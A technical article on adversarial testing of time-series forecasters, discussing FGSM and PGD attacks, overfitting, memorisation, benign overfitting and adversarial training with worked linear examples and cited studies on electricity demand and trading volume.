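# Telling stable forecasting models from overfitted ones by how they respond to adversarial perturbations

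## Forecasting models, perturbed inputs and the meanings of overfitting

A forecasting model, or forecaster, is a trained function that predicts a stretch of future values from a stretch of past ones. Grid operators, hospitals and retailers mostly choose among forecasters by their accuracy on past data not used in training. This accuracy doesn't measure how a forecast changes when its input is slightly wrong. In adversarial testing, a tester searches for the small change to the input that raises the forecast error most, and records the increase. This is a form of behavioural evaluation, which judges a model by its outputs on chosen inputs and ignores its internal parameters.

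A model can be overfitted without being sensitive to perturbations, and the reverse is also possible. Overfitting means, roughly, that the model has fitted accidents of its training data that will not recur. A large rise in error on perturbed inputs therefore does not reliably indicate overfitting, and no single established test distinguishes overfitting from sensitivity.

### A forecaster for hourly electricity demand

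Electricity demand is a convenient example, partly because forecasting it has practical importance. *Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting* (2023) describes demand forecasts as essential to operating and controlling a power system. In *On the Susceptibility and Robustness of Time Series Models*, Galib and Bashyal (2023) trained seven small neural networks on three years of hourly consumption data from PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States. Each network read 23 consecutive hourly values (the input window) and predicted the value for the next hour (the horizon).

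Both can be much longer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, mostly used windows of 128 steps to test time-series foundation models, which are forecasters pretrained on many series and applied to new ones without further training. Their notation covers the general case:

$$f_\phi: \mathbf{x}_{t-L:t} \mapsto \hat{\mathbf{x}}_{t+1:t+T}$$

Here $L$ is the length of the window, $T$ the length of the horizon and $\phi$ the model's parameters. Training adjusts $\phi$ until a loss, some measure of the distance between forecast and outcome, is small on average over the training windows. Two common choices are the mean absolute error and the mean squared error:

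$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{\tau=1}^{T} |\hat{x}_{t+\tau} - x_{t+\tau}| \qquad \text{MSE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{\tau=1}^{T} (\hat{x}_{t+\tau} - x_{t+\tau})^2$$

Squaring gives extra weight to large errors. If a forecast is off by 100, 100, 100 and 500 megawatts over four hours, its MAE is 200 megawatts, while its RMSE (the square root of the MSE, which restores the original units) is about 265. If it were off by 200 megawatts every hour, both would be 200.

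Errors on the training windows understate the error a model will make on new data, so modellers judge it by its error on held-out data, which is used neither to train the model nor to choose it. With three years of demand data, a modeller might train on the first two years, compare candidate models on the next six months and measure the chosen model's error once on the last six months.

### Perturbations, budgets and two attacks

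A perturbation is a vector $\delta$ that the tester adds to the input window, one number per reading. The budget $\epsilon$ caps its size, and the usual measure of size is the maximum-change norm, written $\ell_\infty$:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \epsilon$$

With $\epsilon$ at 50 megawatts, the tester may change all 23 readings at once, each by up to 50 megawatts in either direction. Other norms measure the number of altered readings ($\ell_0$) or the Euclidean length of the change ($\ell_2$). The precision of the measuring instrument is one natural ceiling for $\epsilon$. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that a classifier should not respond to differences too small for the sensor to record.

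Random perturbations are a poor way to find the damage because their effects mostly cancel. For example, a linear forecaster might multiply each of the 23 readings by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1 and add up the results. Randomly raising or lowering each reading by 50 megawatts typically shifts its forecast by about 24 megawatts, but the shift is 115 megawatts when every change has the same sign as its weight.

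The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced for image classifiers, extends this sign-matching to any model with gradients:

$$\mathbf{x}^{\text{adv}} = \mathbf{x} + \epsilon \,\text{sgn}\big(\nabla_{\mathbf{x}} \mathcal{L}(f_\phi(\mathbf{x}), \mathbf{y})\big)$$

The tester first computes the loss $\mathcal{L}$ between the forecast and a reference $\mathbf{y}$, normally the true outcome. Backpropagation, with the parameters held fixed, then gives the gradient of that loss with respect to the input. The sign function discards the gradient's magnitude and keeps only whether raising or lowering each reading would increase the loss. The tester then moves every reading the full distance $\epsilon$ in that direction. This is the worst perturbation in the budget for a linear forecaster, but it may not be for a nonlinear one, because the gradient at the original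 window can poorly predict the loss some distance away.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many short steps:

$$\delta^{k+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{S}}\big(\delta^k + \alpha\,\text{sgn}(\nabla_\delta \mathcal{L}(f_\phi(\mathbf{x}+\delta^k), \mathbf{y}))\big)$$

Projected gradient descent starts at a random point within the budget. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) credits this random start with making the attack stronger than the same iteration started at the original input. Each step recomputes the gradient at the current altered window and moves every reading by the step size $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi_{\mathcal{S}}$ then enforces the budget. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, it cuts any change beyond $\pm\epsilon$ back to $\pm\epsilon$. Zhang and colleagues ran 300 steps per attack.

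How close PGD comes to the true worst case has to be tested empirically. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much higher losses, though they could not exclude isolated points with higher loss. This evidence comes from image classifiers and may not transfer unchanged to forecasting models.

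Forecasting also complicates the choice of $\mathbf{y}$. A tester working on past data knows the outcome, but an attacker on a live system does not, so Zhang and colleagues used the model's own unperturbed forecast as the reference. With that reference, the squared error and its gradient are both zero at the original window, so FGSM has no direction to follow and the random start is necessary. Both methods are white-box attacks because they need the model's gradients, whereas black-box attacks use only inputs and outputs.

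Galib and Bashyal applied these attacks to their electricity models. The clean error (error on unaltered inputs) was an RMSE of 0.02 or 0.03 for all seven networks. The attacked error (error on adversarially perturbed inputs) was between 0.22 and 0.28 under FGSM and between 0.14 and 0.25 under PGD. They tuned the budget and step size separately for different attacks and models, so the higher errors under FGSM are weak evidence that it is the stronger attack. The budgets, between 0.1 and 0.3, were also large. Errors of 0.02 cannot be in megawatts, so they must have rescaled the series. If they used the common scale from 0 to 1, even the smallest budget let every reading move by a tenth of the full range.

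On these figures all seven networks are brittle, meaning that their error rises sharply under a perturbation within the budget, whatever the cause. A stable forecaster is accurate on held-out data, and its error under attacks within the budget stays close to its clean error, even for attacks not used in its training. ("Forecast stability" can also refer to a different property, that successive forecasts of the same hour change little as new data arrive.) We can't tell from the study whether any of the seven is overfitted, because it gives one clean error per network and no training error for comparison.

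### Three things called overfitting

The oldest meaning concerns the training data. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of defences and risks in machine learning, measure it as the generalisation error, the gap between expected loss on test data and on training data:

$$\mathcal{G}_{err} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[\ell(f(x), y)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

For example, an electricity model overfits in this sense if it predicts low demand on Tuesdays because a factory closed on three Tuesdays in the training years. More training data reduces this risk, and having more parameters than the regularities require can increase it.

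A gap between training and held-out error can have causes other than overfitting. If households install heat pumps after the training period ends, held-out error rises even for a model that fitted no accidental patterns in its training data. Forecasters always face some change of this kind because their held-out data come from a later time.

A model can also overfit the test set. If a modeller tries two hundred forecasters on the same final six months and keeps the best, the winning score is partly luck. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls this adaptive overfitting and warns that once a test set has leaked information to the modeller, it can never be a true test set again. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) measures it as the difference between a model's average error on the test points and its expected error on the full distribution. This difference can be large even when the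 model does well on both the training data and the reused test set.

Overfitting to a reused test set seems smaller in practice than the theory allows. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* describes a study of about a hundred Kaggle machine-learning competitions that used fresh test data from the organisers and found little such overfitting. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) recounts a similar result for two image benchmarks. Accuracy on newly collected test sets fell by 3–15% for CIFAR-10 and 11–14% for ImageNet, but a shift in the data explained most of the fall. Selection does some harm at a smaller scale. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found overfitting caused by the search for good training settings in about 40% of runs. None of this evidence is specific to forecasting, where a fresh test set from the same period does not usually exist.

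The third meaning arises only in adversarial training, which fits the model to perturbed inputs so that it will resist them. Mądry and colleagues state the aim as

$$\min_\phi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(f_\phi(\mathbf{x}+\delta), \mathbf{y})\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the examples it produces. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training uses a practical attack instead, and the model may fit patterns specific to that attack. When Mądry and colleagues trained image classifiers on FGSM examples with a large budget, the networks handled those examples well but had no resistance to PGD. *Fast is better than free* (2020) gave the name catastrophic overfitting to the abrupt form of this failure, in which accuracy against PGD drops to 0% during FGSM training,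 on the training data itself.

So exposing this failure takes a stronger attack rather than a held-out set. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, distinguish it on these grounds from robust overfitting, in which error under a given attack keeps falling on training data while rising on held-out data.

### Overfitting and memorisation

Memorisation sounds like another word for overfitting to the training data, but it concerns single records. Duddu and colleagues define it for a classifier as the difference that one record makes to the model's answer on that same record:

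$$\text{mem}(i) = P_{\text{trained with } i}[f(x_i) = y_i] - P_{\text{trained without } i}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

A value near one means that the model predicts the record correctly only because the record was in its training data. Overfitting is an average over whole data sets, so it and this memorization of single records need not occur together. The survey shows this with synthetic two-class data and a network with two hidden layers of ten neurons each.

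| Case | Construction of the data | Overfitting | Memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Classes well apart in training and test data | No | No |
| C2 | Noise in the test data carries some points across the decision boundary | Yes | No |
| C3 | Noise in the training data brings the classes close together; test data still separable | No | Yes |
| C4 | Noise in both | Yes | Yes |

C2 is a somewhat doubtful case of overfitting, because the test data changed and the network had fitted nothing accidental. It counts only because the survey defines overfitting by the gap between training and test performance. The heat-pump problem is a larger example of the same thing. C3 is more instructive for forecasting. A model may know the demand curve of Christmas Day only from the two Christmases in its training data, and forecast the next one better because it memorised them. Duddu and colleagues expect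 real applications to show C4, which combines overfitting and memorisation, and this is perhaps why the two words are so often used interchangeably in practice.

For a forecaster, the natural counterpart of the definition is the change in error on a window when the model is trained without it. But windows overlap. If each has 23 hours of input and one hour of output, and they start an hour apart, each reading appears in up to 24 windows. Leaving out a single window therefore removes almost none of its readings from the training data, so the comparison has to leave out a whole block of time.

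### From sensitivity to evidence of overfitting

An attack measures sensitivity, which is how much the forecast, and with it the error, changes per unit of change in the input. Sensitivity is weak evidence of overfitting. For example, a forecaster that predicts the next hour will equal the last one has no fitted parameters, so it cannot have fitted noise in the training data, but an attacker who moves the last reading by 0.25 still moves its forecast by 0.25. On the PJM data, that would put its attacked error in the same region as those of the seven networks.

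Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier with little capacity, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on the original images and 99% on images perturbed with FGSM. They concluded that such vulnerability comes mainly from linear behaviour across many inputs, and argued against earlier explanations involving overfitting.

Attacks can still help test for overfitting if the errors they cause are reweighted. *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples* (Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári, 2019) describes such a test for image classifiers. The attack must leave the true class of each image unchanged and must not alter images that the model already gets wrong. Because the attack produces many new errors, the method weights each error by the image's probability under the original data distribution divided by its probability under the attacked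 one. If the model is independent of the data set, the weighted error and the ordinary error have the same expected value, however sensitive the model is to the attack. A gap too large to be explained by chance is evidence that the model depends on the data set. When applied as a check to ImageNet classifiers and their training sets, the method rejected independence with near certainty. It found no sign of overfitting to the test set.

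In this design, the evidence of overfitting comes from a comparison whose result is known in advance for a model that is not overfitted, rather than from the raw attacked error or the number of successful attacks. Forecasting has no ready equivalent. The method assumes that the input determines the correct answer without noise, but 23 hours of demand do not determine the 24th, and Werpachowski and colleagues left noisy labels to later work. A perturbation may also change the right answer, since if the last reading really had been 50 megawatts higher, the next hour probably would have been higher too.

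A rise in error under attack is evidence of overfitting only to the extent that overfitted forecasters show it more than equally accurate ones that are not overfitted. To judge this, a tester needs at least the clean error on both training and held-out windows, the results of the same attack at the same budget on both, and some account of how far a good forecast should have moved in response.

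## Why models with equal accuracy can differ under attack

Two forecasters can be equally accurate on held-out data and still react very differently to the same attack. In *ASAT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) trained a linear model and an LSTM (a recurrent neural network) to forecast the trading volume of Tokyo stocks over the next five minutes. The mean squared error on test data was 0.808 for the linear model and 0.801 for the LSTM. An attack that could change every input by up to 0.001 then raised the squared error by 0.00024 for the linear model and by 0.000056 for the LSTM, roughly a quarter as much. Both increases are tiny because the attack could change the inputs only slightly.

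Held-out error measures how a forecaster performs on inputs that actually occur, while an attack tests it on nearby inputs, many of which almost never occur. For linear forecasters, the difference can be calculated exactly.

### The worst case for a linear forecaster

A linear forecaster predicts the weighted sum $w \cdot x$, and a perturbation $\delta$ moves its forecast by $w \cdot \delta$. If no reading may change by more than $\epsilon$, each term $w_i\delta_i$ is at most $\epsilon|w_i|$, and matching the signs reaches this maximum for every term at once. The largest possible shift is therefore

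$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} |w \cdot \delta| = \epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon\|w\|_1$$

The attacker can push the forecast up or down by this amount, and picks the direction that takes it further from the outcome $y$. The worst squared error is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big(y - w\cdot(x+\delta)\big)^2 = \big(|y - w\cdot x| + \epsilon\|w\|_1\big)^2$$

Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, prove this for other kinds of budget too. If the budget limits the perturbation's Euclidean length, for example, the Euclidean norm $\|w\|_2$ replaces $\|w\|_1$. They also show that the expected attacked error is between one and two times the sum of the clean mean squared error and $\epsilon^2\|w\|^2$, using the norm that matches the budget. So if two linear forecasters have the same clean error, any large difference under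 attack must come from the size of their weights.

If each reading has independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the resulting change in the forecast has standard deviation $\sigma\|w\|_2$. For a window of 23 readings, $\|w\|_1$ can be up to $\sqrt{23} \approx 4.8$ times $\|w\|_2$, which is the ratio of 115 to 24 megawatts in the earlier example.

### A forecaster with three inputs

Suppose the last three readings are 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2, and a forecaster gives them the weights $(2+c,\ -1-2c,\ c)$, most recent first. Rearranging the terms makes the role of $c$ clearer:

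$$\hat{x}_{t+1} = 2x_t - x_{t-1} + c\,(x_t - 2x_{t-1} + x_{t-2})$$

The first two terms continue the straight line through the last two readings. The bracket is the second difference, which measures how much the slope has just changed, and it is zero when the three readings lie on a line. The forecast is therefore 10.3 for every $c$. All forecasters in this family agree on every straight-line series, so straight-line held-out data cannot separate them.

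If the outcome is 10.4, the four forecasters below all have a clean squared error of 0.01, but they differ a lot under attack.

| $c$ | Weights | Worst shift, $\epsilon = 0.1$ | Standard deviation of shift, $\sigma = 0.1$ | Worst squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.5, 0, −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 2, −1, 0 | 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 3, −3, 1 | 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 7, −11, 5 | 2.3 | 1.40 | 5.76 |

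With $c = 5$, the attacker can change the readings to 10.1, 10.0 and 10.3, and the forecast jumps from 10.3 to 12.6.

Fitting a model to a few noisy observations can produce such a forecaster. Suppose the series rises by 0.1 per step, and the modeller has one training example, in which the inputs 10.00, 10.10 and 10.21 are followed by 10.37. The last two values are off the true line by only 0.01 and 0.07. Continuing the line through the last two inputs gives 10.32, which is 0.05 too low. The second difference is 0.01, so the training error is zero only when $c = 5$.

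With more examples, least squares sets

$$c = \frac{\sum_i s_i r_i}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

where $s_i$ is the second difference in window $i$ and $r_i$ is the error left by the straight-line forecast. When the training windows are nearly straight, the denominator is small and a handful of accidental errors can decide the value of $c$. With a great deal of data and independent noise, the same formula settles at $c = -2/3$, which has a worst shift of 0.23. In this series, $c = 5$ is overfitted.

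Held-out data would normally reveal this difference if they were also noisy, since the expected squared error is 196 times the noise variance for $c = 5$ and about 3.3 times for $c = -2/3$. But if the held-out readings have very little noise, both errors are close to zero. The best argument for using attacks to look for overfitting is that they still reveal the difference in this case, because they supply the bend that the held-out data lack.

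The same example shows that a strong response to perturbation doesn't prove overfitting. In the quadratic series 1, 4, 9, 16, the forecaster with $c = 1$ predicts the last value exactly from the first three, whereas $c = 0$ gives 14 and $c = -0.5$ gives 13. No other set of three weights is exact for every quadratic series. A tester who knows only that the forecaster with $c = 1$ responds three and a half times as strongly as the one with $c = -0.5$ can't tell whether the first has fitted noise or real acceleration, because the correct size of a response depends on the series.

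### From weights to the input Jacobian

A neural network has no fixed weight for each reading. Its nearest equivalent is the input Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each forecast value with respect to each reading:

$$J_{\tau i}(x) = \frac{\partial \hat{x}_{t+\tau}}{\partial x_i}, \qquad f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + J(x)\,\delta$$

For the forecast $\tau$ steps ahead, row $\tau$ of $J$ takes the place of $w$, so a small attack can shift that forecast by about $\epsilon\sum_i |J_{\tau i}|$. A single perturbation usually can't produce the largest shift at every forecast step, because the signs of the entries differ from row to row.

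The Jacobian also changes from window to window. A demand forecasting model might barely respond to its inputs at night and respond strongly during the morning rise, so attacking one window reveals little about the others. The linear approximation also gets worse as the perturbation budget grows. Many networks are built from units that are linear on either side of a threshold. For these networks, the Jacobian is exact until a perturbation pushes some unit across its threshold, and can be badly wrong after that.

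Attacks normally follow the gradient of the loss, which for a one-step forecast with squared error is $2(\hat{x} - y)$ times the Jacobian. The rise in loss therefore depends on the clean error as well as the Jacobian, so a less accurate model can look more sensitive because its errors are larger. Zhang, Li and colleagues measure the sensitivity to each input by the largest rise in loss when only that input can change. They show that for small budgets this is approximately $\epsilon$ times the average absolute loss gradient for that input. In their five-minute comparison, the linear model and the LSTM had mean absolute errors of 0.700 and 0.690, so the fourfold difference under attack must come mostly from their Jacobians.

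### Overfitting that leaves accuracy intact

Fitting noise usually increases held-out error, but in benign overfitting a model fits noisy training data exactly and still predicts new data almost as well as possible. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, studied such models under adversarial attack. Their main case is linear regression with more weights than training examples, where many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. They use the set with the smallest Euclidean norm.

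Suppose a model is trained on 100 examples whose outcomes contain noise with variance 1. Besides the useful inputs, each example has 10,000 useless ones, each with variance 1/10,000. With so many useless inputs, the model can find a combination of them that reproduces the noise in all 100 examples. In a new example, the useless inputs take different random values, so their contributions to the prediction nearly cancel and add only about 100/10,000 = 0.01 to the expected squared error.

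However, the weights must be large to reproduce noise of variance 1 from such small inputs. Their squares sum to about 100, which gives a Euclidean norm of 10. An attacker with a Euclidean budget of 0.1 can then shift the forecast by 1.0, one standard deviation of the noise. With 10,000 examples and a million useless inputs of the same total variance, the added clean error would still be 0.01, but the same attack would shift the forecast by 10.

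Hao and Zhang prove a general version of this. For any fixed budget, as the number of training examples grows, the error beyond the unavoidable noise goes to zero while the attacked error goes to infinity. They assume that the training examples are independent, the true relationship is linear with bounded weights, the input variance is spread over a long tail of weak directions, and the noise doesn't shrink too quickly. The result also holds for the maximum-change budget, which allows every perturbation their Euclidean budget allows and more. They prove a similar result for very wide two-layer networks whose weights stay close to their starting values during training.

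The model becomes brittle because it fits noise in the training data, and having more weights than examples is not enough to cause this. Without noise, the fitted weights are a projection of the true weights and cannot be larger, so the model stays robust even though it fits the training data perfectly.

The paper also considers ridge regression, which penalises the sum of squared weights. Under some further conditions, no penalty keeps the clean error within a constant multiple of the unpenalised model's while also keeping the attacked error bounded. This result concerns how fast the clean error falls as data accumulate, so a penalised forecaster could still have acceptable clean and attacked errors with the data a modeller has.

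However, a model that has fitted noise is not necessarily brittle. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) proved in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* that adversarially trained linear classifiers can overfit noisy training data and still come close to the best possible error, both with and without an attack, if the perturbations are moderate. Hao and Zhang consider this result consistent with their own theorem because this result concerns data with little noise.

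### The law of robustness

Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke asked a more general question: how smooth can any model be if it has fitted noise? They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the Euclidean size of the change in the input that caused it. For a linear forecaster this is just $\|w\|_2$. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021) they proved that, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

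$$\text{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \kappa\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $d$ the number of inputs, $p$ the number of parameters, and $\kappa$ how far the training error is below the noise level. A model with about as many parameters as examples can fit the data, but its Lipschitz constant is at least of order $\sqrt{d}$. A smooth fit needs about $nd$ parameters. For two years of hourly windows with 23 readings each, a smooth fit would need roughly 400,000 parameters instead of the 17,500 that are enough to fit the data, if we ignore the constants and the theorem applies.

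The law of robustness may well not apply to forecasting. As *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) restates it, the theorem requires independent examples, and successive windows of a time series are not independent. It also requires outcomes that remain noisy once the input is known, and inputs that satisfy isoperimetry. Isoperimetry means that any smooth function of the inputs stays close to its average with high probability, as it does for Gaussian inputs.

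*Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) replaces independent inputs with a stationary Markov chain, in which each input depends only on the one before, and obtains the same rate. The result still requires the outcomes to be independent of one another given the whole sequence of inputs. In ordinary forecasting, the outcome for one window is a reading in the next window, so the sequence of inputs determines it and no noise is left. The extension therefore does not seem to cover a forecaster that predicts the next value of its own input series.

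The law also gives only a lower bound on the sensitivity of a model of a certain size after fitting noise, and a larger model may be much more sensitive than its bound requires. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues (2023) on random-feature models, which remain non-robust however many parameters they have. Hao and Zhang present their result as disproving the conjecture, suggested by the law, that more parameters would make benignly overfitted models robust, but the result does not contradict the law itself. A linear model has one parameter per input, so $p = d$ and the bound becomes $\kappa\sqrt{n}$ however many inputs there are. This is the same growth with $n$ as in the calculation with useless inputs.

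The more serious problem for a tester is that a model can be sensitive without fitting noise, as with the forecaster with $c = 1$. Under these assumptions, we can conclude only that a model that fits noise must be sensitive.

### Brittle inputs that carry information

Ilyas and colleagues (2019) argued that brittle features, which a small perturbation can destroy, can still help a model predict new data, and that a model may rely on them for this reason. If so, brittleness is not necessarily a sign of overfitting.

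Ribeiro and Schön give a regression example, adapted from a classification problem by Tsipras and colleagues. In a slightly simplified form, the target has variance 1, and each of $m$ inputs is the target plus its own independent noise of variance 1, with the sum divided by $\sqrt{m}$. A demand forecaster that reads temperatures from a hundred weather stations would have similar inputs. The sensible forecast averages the noisy measurements by giving each scaled input a weight of $1/\sqrt{m}$. Its expected squared error is $1/m$, and the absolute values of its weights sum to $\sqrt{m}$.

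With 100 inputs, the expected squared error is 0.01, and changing every input by 0.1 shifts the forecast by 1.0. Both figures match the benign overfitting calculation, although the perturbation budget there was Euclidean. But this forecaster has not overfitted, because its weights come from the true distribution rather than from training data. Retraining on fresh data is one way to distinguish it from an overfitted model, since weights that carry real information should stay roughly the same while those fitted to noise would change.

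How brittle this forecaster looks depends partly on the budget. Dividing by $\sqrt{m}$ makes each input smaller as the number of inputs grows. With 100 inputs, each has a standard deviation of only 0.14, so a budget of 0.1 is most of a standard deviation. If the tester instead allowed a change of 10% of each input's standard deviation, the forecast would shift by 0.14 for any number of inputs. The typical clean error would still fall from 0.1 with 100 inputs to 0.01 with 10,000, so the shift would remain the larger part of the attacked error, but that error would no longer grow without limit.

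### Adversarial training and clean accuracy

If some brittleness comes from fitted noise, then training against attacks might also improve accuracy on unaltered data. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, explain why this could happen. With the worst-case formula, adversarial training of a linear forecaster amounts to minimising

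$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(|y_i - w\cdot x_i| + \epsilon\|w\|_1\big)^2$$

With no attack left to compute, the problem becomes ordinary regression with a penalty on large weights. It closely resembles the lasso, a standard remedy for overfitting that adds a multiple of $\|w\|_1$ to the mean squared error. On data from 442 diabetes patients, the two methods gave almost indistinguishable weights over a range of penalties. Limiting the perturbation's Euclidean norm instead gives something close to ridge regression, as does training with random noise.

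But a small budget may not prevent overfitting at all. When there are more weights than examples and no example is redundant, Ribeiro and colleagues prove that every budget up to a certain threshold produces a model that fits the training data exactly, noise included. To see why, consider a single training example with outcome 1, an input of Euclidean length 1 and forecast $a$. With a Euclidean budget, training minimises $|1-a| + \epsilon|a|$. If $\epsilon$ is below 1, moving $a$ from 0 towards 1 always reduces this sum, so the model fits the example perfectly. If $\epsilon$ is above 1, the minimum is at $a = 0$. Ridge regression with penalty $\lambda$ would instead give $1/(1+\lambda)$, which shrinks gradually as $\lambda$ grows.

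In their simulations with 60 examples and 200 inputs, the switch occurred at the predicted budget, where the model abruptly began to fit the training data exactly. At the other extreme, a large enough budget sets every weight to zero, which makes the forecaster perfectly stable because its forecasts no longer depend on its inputs.

The ASAT study is an early test on real series. Zhang, Li and colleagues forecast hourly and five-minute trading volumes from 160 inputs, which were the prices and volumes in the previous 12 time slots and in the same slot on the previous 20 days. They trained and tuned on data from 2017 and tested on January and February 2018. Adaptively scaled adversarial training (ASAT) gives each input its own perturbation budget, proportional to the input's size and inversely proportional to its loss gradient. It also averages the loss over the clean input and several perturbed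 versions. The figures below are mean squared errors on clean test data, averaged over five training runs.

| Data | Model | Ordinary training | Standard adversarial training | ASAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly | Linear | 0.227 | 0.207 | 0.206 |
| Hourly | LSTM | 0.223 | 0.221 | 0.220 |
| Hourly | Transformer | 0.219 | 0.219 | 0.201 |
| Five-minute | Linear | 0.808 | 0.677 | 0.671 |
| Five-minute | LSTM | 0.801 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
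| Five-minute | Transformer | 0.665 | 0.658 | 0.626 |

ASAT had the lowest clean error in all six cases. Standard adversarial training helped in four, made no difference in one and hurt in one. On the hourly data, ASAT's improvement was statistically significant for the linear model and the Transformer (a network built on attention) but not for the LSTM. These tests compare training runs on a single two-month test period, so we can't tell whether the gain would recur in another year.

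The gain from adversarial training also calls for caution because it depended on the perturbation budget. For the five-minute Transformer with a one-step attack, the error was 0.672 at a budget of 0.001, 0.625 at 0.002 and 0.635 at 0.005, compared with 0.665 without adversarial training. These appear to be test errors, and if the budget was chosen using them, some of the improvement comes from picking the value that scored best on the test data. Some of the baselines were also weak. On the five-minute data, the ordinary linear model and all three versions of the LSTM had higher errors than a plain 20-day average, which had an error of 0.700.

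My guess would be an odd basis for a reference, but the pattern at least fits the penalty explanation.

The linear model gained most. Many of its 160 inputs were near-duplicates, such as the opening, closing, high and low prices of the same time slot, and shrinking the weights ought to help in that situation. The study's tables include no lasso or ridge baseline, so it is unclear whether the attacks added anything that an ordinary penalty would not.

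Zhang, Li and colleagues also offer more direct evidence about overfitting. They trained the five-minute linear model with three random seeds and found that the ordinary versions were sensitive to different inputs each time, which they took as a sign that the models had fitted false clues. The ASAT versions consistently relied on recent time slots. But near-duplicate inputs could produce the same differences between seeds even if the models had not fitted noise. When four prices move together, the data barely determine how the model should divide its weight among them, so the division can depend on the seed. An attacker can still exploit that division by raising one price and lowering another, which rarely happens in the held-out data.

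Less sensitive models were not always more accurate either. Standard adversarial training reduced the five-minute LSTM's rise in loss under the maximum-change attack from 0.000056 to 0.000048 but increased its clean error from 0.801 to 0.820.

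## How perturbations for forecasters are built

Most of the attacks so far have altered a single window and let every reading change by up to $\epsilon$. Anyone testing a real forecaster also has to decide what the attack should achieve, how much access it has to the model, which readings and series it may change, and by how much. Two tests with the same stated budget of 0.1 can differ greatly in strength because of these choices.

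### Goals

An untargeted attack looks for the perturbation that makes the forecast most wrong. A targeted attack tries to bring the forecast close to a sequence $\mathbf{y}'$ that the tester has chosen, for example one with a false evening peak:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f(\mathbf{x}+\delta), \mathbf{y}\big) \qquad\qquad \min_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f(\mathbf{x}+\delta), \mathbf{y}'\big)$$

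Steering a forecast towards a chosen target can show damage only if the target lies much further from the true values than the model's usual forecasts do. *Fre-CW* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) built its targets by raising every true value by 10% of its absolute size. On weather data, its attack on PatchTST, a Transformer forecaster, cut the average distance between forecast and target from 0.216 to 0.086. But values in a normalised series are mostly around 1 or smaller, so this target lies within about 0.1 of the truth, and the attacked forecast may well have been more accurate than the original.

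In an untargeted attack, the loss determines what counts as damage. Miermont, Fiandrino and Suarez-Tangil attacked neural networks that forecast how much capacity a mobile cell will need next (*On the Effects of Online Black-Box Attacks against Mobile Network Capacity Forecasters*). With traffic scaled from 0 to 1, their loss is about 1 for any shortage, however small, while for a large surplus it roughly equals the size of the surplus.

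The attack changed the forecasts by similar amounts on two data sets, by an average of 21% for cells in Milan and 17% for data from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). But the loss rose from 0.13 to 0.31 in Milan and from 0.13 to 0.23 on the ITU data. More of the Milan forecasts had been just above demand, where a small decrease causes a shortage. Shortages rose from 2.9% to 10.5% of forecasts in Milan and from 2.3% to 4.4% on the ITU data.

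### Access to the model

FGSM and PGD need the model's gradients, which are normally available for an in-house model. Someone testing a forecaster through a commercial interface sees only its outputs. They can query it repeatedly to find changes that raise the loss, as *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) does for forecasters built on language models. They can also build a perturbation on a substitute model, but it may not work on the forecaster they are testing.

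Perturbations computed on one model can have almost no effect on another. In one experiment in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, FGSM perturbations computed on TimesNet, a convolutional network, raised its mean squared error on road-traffic data by 86%, but raised the error of three other networks by only 0.17% on average. We can infer almost nothing from that small rise about how the other three would respond to attacks designed for them. Since a weak attack makes every model look stable, a tester who has a model's gradients should use them.

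### Which readings may change

A limit on the size of each change can go together with a limit on how many readings change at all:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \qquad \|\delta\|_0 \le rL$$

Here $r$ is the share of the $L$ time steps that the attack may alter, and $\epsilon$ is the most it may change any one reading. With a window of 128 steps and $r = 0.5$, an attack may alter at most 64 readings. Zhang and colleagues varied $r$ between 0.5 and 1 and $\epsilon$ between 0.25 and 5. A small $r$ is suited to testing how a model responds to a few faulty readings, while $r = 1$ is suited to testing its response to errors throughout the window.

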